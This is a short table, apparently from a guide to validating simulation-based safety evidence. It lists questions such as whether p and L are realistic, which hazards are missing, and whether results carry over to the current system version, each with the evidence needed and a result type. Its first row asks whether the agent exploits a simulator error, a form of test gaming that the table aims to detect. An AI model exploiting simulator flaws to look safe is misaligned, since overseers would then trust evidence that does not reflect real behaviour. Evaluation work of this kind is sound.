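| Does the agent exploit a simulator error? | Similar choices with finer time steps or in a second simulator | Comparison, rate |
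| Are p and L realistic? | Field records with intervals, and results on both sides of the break-even point | Comparison, rate |
| Which hazards are missing? | A review of real incidents by people who did not build the simulator, and tests with hazards absent from training | Comparison, rate |
| Do the test situations match those in use? | Separate results for each condition, weighted by how often it occurs in the field | Comparison, rate |
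| Does an accelerated test give the right answer? | The weights, a check against ordinary simulation, and real data that support the model of normal conditions | Rate |
| Does the simulator predict real behaviour? | Paired trials in randomly chosen real situations, with every disagreement reported | Rate |
| Does the evidence apply to the current system? | The version tested, a list of later changes, and new tests after any change that could affect the hazard | Rate |
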